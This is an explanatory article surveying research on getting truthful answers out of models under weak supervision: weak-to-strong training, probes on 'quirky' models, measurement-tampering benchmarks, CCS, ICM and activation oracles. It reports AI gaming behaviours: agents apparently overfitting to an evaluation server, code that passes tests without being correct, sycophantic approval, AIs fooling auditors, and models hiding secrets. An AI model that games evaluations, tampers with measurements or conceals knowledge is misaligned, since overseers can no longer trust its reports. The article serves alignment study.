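When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at that peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language questions and 5 points for reward models, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor answers 70% of questions correctly, a student that knew every answer would agree with it 70% of the time. A student that agrees 80% of the time must have repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions, which is a third of all the questions the supervisor got wrong.

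Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is the opposite of the engineer example, in which a more capable AI learned to predict which faults the engineer would miss. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have difficulty learning a small model's errors from limited data. In early tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate, since a future model will probably know a lot about how people behave.

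To reduce copying, they added a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions. If the student gives a 90% chance that a statement is true and the supervisor labels it false, the label pulls the prediction towards 0 and the added term pulls it towards 1. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student matched the truth more often than the labels it had learned from.

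The term reinforces wrong predictions as well as right ones, so it helps only where the student's own predictions are more accurate than the supervisor's. It slightly lowered performance when the student was small.

### Later work on weak supervisors

Theorists have since offered several reasons why students outperform their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, limits on how closely the student fits the labels, and stopping training early. It also studies the effect of the number of labelled examples.

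*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) separates two kinds of error in a simplified setting, linear regression. The student inherits all of the supervisor's errors in the patterns it learns, while filtering out noise in those it doesn't. Anything the supervisor can't represent also limits the student. So a student can remove some of a supervisor's noise, much as the psychologists' models did, but it can't correct a blind spot it has learned from the labels.

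A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. The student may filter out most of one supervisor's errors but learn most of the errors of another that is equally accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that choosing supervisors without considering which errors the student inherits can give much worse results than the best choice. Choosing well requires some correct labels.

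In 2026, AI agents greatly improved on human researchers' results in one version of the experiment. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days adapting four promising methods to a pair of small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

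However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. The agents had access to a server that evaluated their methods, and calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so they may have found methods that suited that particular test. Anthropic says the main difficulty now is designing measures that agents can improve on without overfitting.

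### Quirky models and probes

A model's output shows only what it has learned to say, which may not be all it has learned. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers, then looked for the correct ones in the models' internal activations.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. Eight open models were each trained separately on 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

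A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mallen and colleagues read these activations with probes, simple classifiers like those used on the chess model Maia-2. Each probe was a weighted sum of one layer's activations, like the formulas Goldberg fitted to the psychologists' ratings, and did not use the model's written output.

The probes were trained only on prompts with Alice's name. For those prompts, the right answer is also the answer that the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two answers differ only when the name changes to Bob. This is the same ambiguity as between the direct translator and the human simulator.

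The score was again a PGR, this time calculated from AUROCs. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers set the bottom of the scale, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions set the top. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have scored about 0.

The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap when only the name changed. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the bottom of the scale (0.53) and the top (0.87).

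These figures depend on which layer is probed. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used only Alice's questions to choose the earliest layer where a probe performed almost as well as one on the best layer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" also describes an alarm that measures how unusual the model's activations are compared with those for Alice's easy questions. The alarm doesn't give answers, but it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. A developer could use such an alarm to decide which answers to check without knowing the right ones.

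The results are encouraging for models that have learned both the truth and a systematic error. But Alice's prompts directly trained these models to keep calculating the right answers. A model trained only on the moderators' verdicts would have no equivalent of those prompts, and it might never learn what the slang word means.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a version of the diamond vault in code for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the shine, the hardness and the printed description of the contents. In one example, the protector alters the code behind the shine and description measurements, and the robber then swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. All three measurements wrongly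 indicate that the diamond is still there.

The training data consisted of 5,000 trusted examples, which had no tampering and always had correct measurements, and 20,000 more complicated examples, in which the measurements could be wrong. In 10% of the complicated examples, all three measurements falsely indicated a diamond. The detectors could learn from the measurements but not from labels showing whether a diamond was really there.

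The score was the AUROC for telling real diamonds from fake ones. A detector that had only learned to predict the measurements would score about 0.5, because those are the same for real and fake diamonds.

One method used failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, somebody has probably tried to tamper with the measurements. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. They then used it on cases where all the measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering would leave similar traces in the activations.

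They repeated the tests on three other datasets, with mixed results.

| What the detector had to judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the diamond was still in the vault | Four methods clearly beat simple training on the measurements |
| Whether an AI in a story would meet a profit target or only fool the auditors | The probe for traces of tampering did best but was far from perfect |
| Whether a text met a certain condition | The same probe helped, but a large gap remained |
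| Whether a program was correct or only passed its tests | No method did better than simple training |

The article is inconsistent about how well the four methods did on the diamonds. One passage says none came close to a probe trained on the correct answers, but two others say the methods almost matched it.

The programs are the most realistic of the four datasets and gave the worst results. Suppose a function should add two numbers, and its tests are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A function that doubles the first number passes both. Developers who reward a model for passing tests already face this problem. But the models in the study were small and had trouble predicting even the test results, so their activations may not have contained the information a detector would need.

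On the story dataset, some simple methods scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually rated successful deception above real profit. A developer without the correct answers would not have known to reverse the ratings. None of these experiments trained a model to avoid detection, which could happen if developers used a detector's score as a reward.

### Searching for consistency

The methods so far all start from some trusted labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth with no labels at all, by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

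1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average for each answer, so that a probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p<sub>yes</sub> and p<sub>no</sub>, with the smallest possible loss.

The loss for each question is

(p<sub>yes</sub> + p<sub>no</sub> − 1)² + (the smaller of p<sub>yes</sub> and p<sub>no</sub>)²

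The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had a large effect on only one model, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

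### Finding somebody else's opinion

Other properties are consistent in this way too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the others. Its loss would be zero, although its answers would have nothing to do with the truth.

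The theorem shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by training probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they added a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy fell to chance, and many of its probes detected the added word perfectly. When they instead added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", CCS predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Two other methods that don't use labels failed in the same way.

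In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her opinion of the final example. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's answer on companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet needs to track what different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. If so, a search for consistency could find a human simulator. But they acknowledge that their probes may not have detected an opinion. In the film reviews, a probe could get the same result by checking whether "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the word at the end of the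 prompt.

The quirky models provide further evidence against relying on consistency alone. CCS recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, as its inventors intended.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement to consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It maximises

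α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the task is to label 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 12 as true or false. If the labels are true, false, true and false, a model given any three can predict the fourth, because correct arithmetic explains them all. If the last two labels are swapped, no familiar rule explains all four. Labelling everything true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the method subtracts points when two different answers to the same question are both labelled true.

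The search starts with about eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the other labels.
2. Correct any contradictions this creates.
3. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Developers then train the model on the finished labels. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 models trained on different labels.

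| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Ordinary human labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |

In the last row, the researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the majority vote of four people, so the score measures agreement with the majority's opinion.

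A better test of whether models could surpass human labels was to have them guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the correct answers were known, but people guessed correctly only 60% of the time. Models using ICM's labels were right about 80% of the time, the same as models using correct labels.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. Without giving the model the rule, they counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. The method can find a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it can't determine which concept the developers have in mind.

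They then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another reward model gave these scores, so they show that the method is practical for building an assistant, but not that the assistant is more truthful.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for ICM's success. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description in terms of what the pretrained model has already learned. ICM therefore depends on whether the truth is simpler for the model than the alternatives, which is also what decided between the two reporters for the vault.

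### Harder tests of methods without labels

Standard benchmarks may make the truth too easy to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three complications that real data often have. They tested probes and prompts that used no labels, and a probe trained on labels for the easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

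In some datasets, another feature was more prominent than the truth. One dataset contained true and false political statements that leaned left or right, and most methods found the leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. In the maths problems, adding a character's agreement or extra punctuation to a randomly chosen solution also lowered performance.

Other datasets were unbalanced. For example, 99% or all of the computer commands in the training data were safe, and the method had to recognise malicious ones. A third type mixed maths problems with political claims that have no factual answer, such as what a government ought to do. A good method would have high confidence on the maths problems and low confidence on the political claims.

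No method did reliably well on any of the three complications. Combining several probes helped in some cases, as did using easy labels together with a search for consistency. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself, but used a related method that needs less compute and that other research had found to be about as accurate. The political statements still show that Farquhar and colleagues' criticism applies beyond made-up prompts about bananas.

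### Telling the model how good its supervisor is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small tests of its method, in which the prompt describes the flawed supervisor during training and a better one when people use the model.

In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for approving it, where s was the supervisor's "suggestibility". The prompts described supervisors with s from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and a supervisor with s of zero in testing. Comparison models trained on the same rewards without these descriptions. The method would have failed if the models given descriptions had done no better than the comparison models.

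Accuracy averaged 73.8% with the descriptions and 51.5% without them, and the rate of wrongly approved answers fell from 47.9% to 21.6%. The average combines six training runs that worked well with three that stayed sycophantic.

The test is also easier than it looks. Rejecting a wrong answer earns more than approving it when s is below 1, so the model had trained with some supervisors who rewarded honesty. At a suggestibility of zero, it only had to continue the same behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's objection concerns a harder case, in which every supervisor in training rewards the same mistake.

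In the other experiment, every training example had a political slant. Each training prompt named the slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the test prompt asked for an unbiased article. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the slant named in its prompts. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, though it also refused more requests. The method therefore undid a little under half of the damage from the slanted data (15.0 of 32.2 points). Leaving out such data, where possible, would work better.

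### Explaining activations in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. These models are close to the reporter in the vault example.

They trained each oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the other model's instructions. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true, or predict the text just before or after the activations.

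They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one game, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Other models followed a hidden instruction in their prompt, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation method. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's written answers, such as having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

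This is progress, because the oracle had never trained on activations from models with secrets. But it got the secret word wrong almost four times out of five. An oracle also always answers fluently, so a user may find it hard to tell when an answer is a guess.

Another difficulty, raised in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone, much as a human simulator answers from the video alone. On many questions, this would give the same answers as reading what the model had worked out. The secret words are a better test than most because they don't appear in the text. The paper improves the training data and gives the oracle activations from several layers at once, but it says the largest gains will probably come from improving the task of predicting nearby text.

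### What real cases may lack

In all of these experiments that test for truth, the researchers had the correct answers and could use them for more than the final score. Burns and colleagues checked their weak-to-strong methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half the language questions until the end. Roger and colleagues used correct labels to choose which detectors to present. CCS separates answers into two groups without identifying which is the true one, so its reported accuracy is for whichever labeling of the groups scored better. With a question that nobody can answer, developers would have to make these choices without correct labels, and a good probe used the wrong way round would be wrong most of the time.

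The models' training text probably also contained the right answers, since people wrote much of it and can solve school maths problems and judge film reviews. The blog posts are a partial exception, because people are bad at guessing the author's gender. Burns and colleagues warn that knowledge beyond human ability may be harder to bring out, because no one would have expressed it in the training text.

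Sandwiching is one way to make the tests more realistic. Researchers choose a task that experts can do but the available supervisors can't, let the method learn only from those supervisors, and score the results against the experts' answers. This replaces artificial errors with real human ones, but it can't test the method on questions that are too hard for the experts.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose human reviewers miss 10% of a model's false answers and a probe misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of the false answers will get past both. If the probe has learned the reviewers' misconceptions, the full 10% could.
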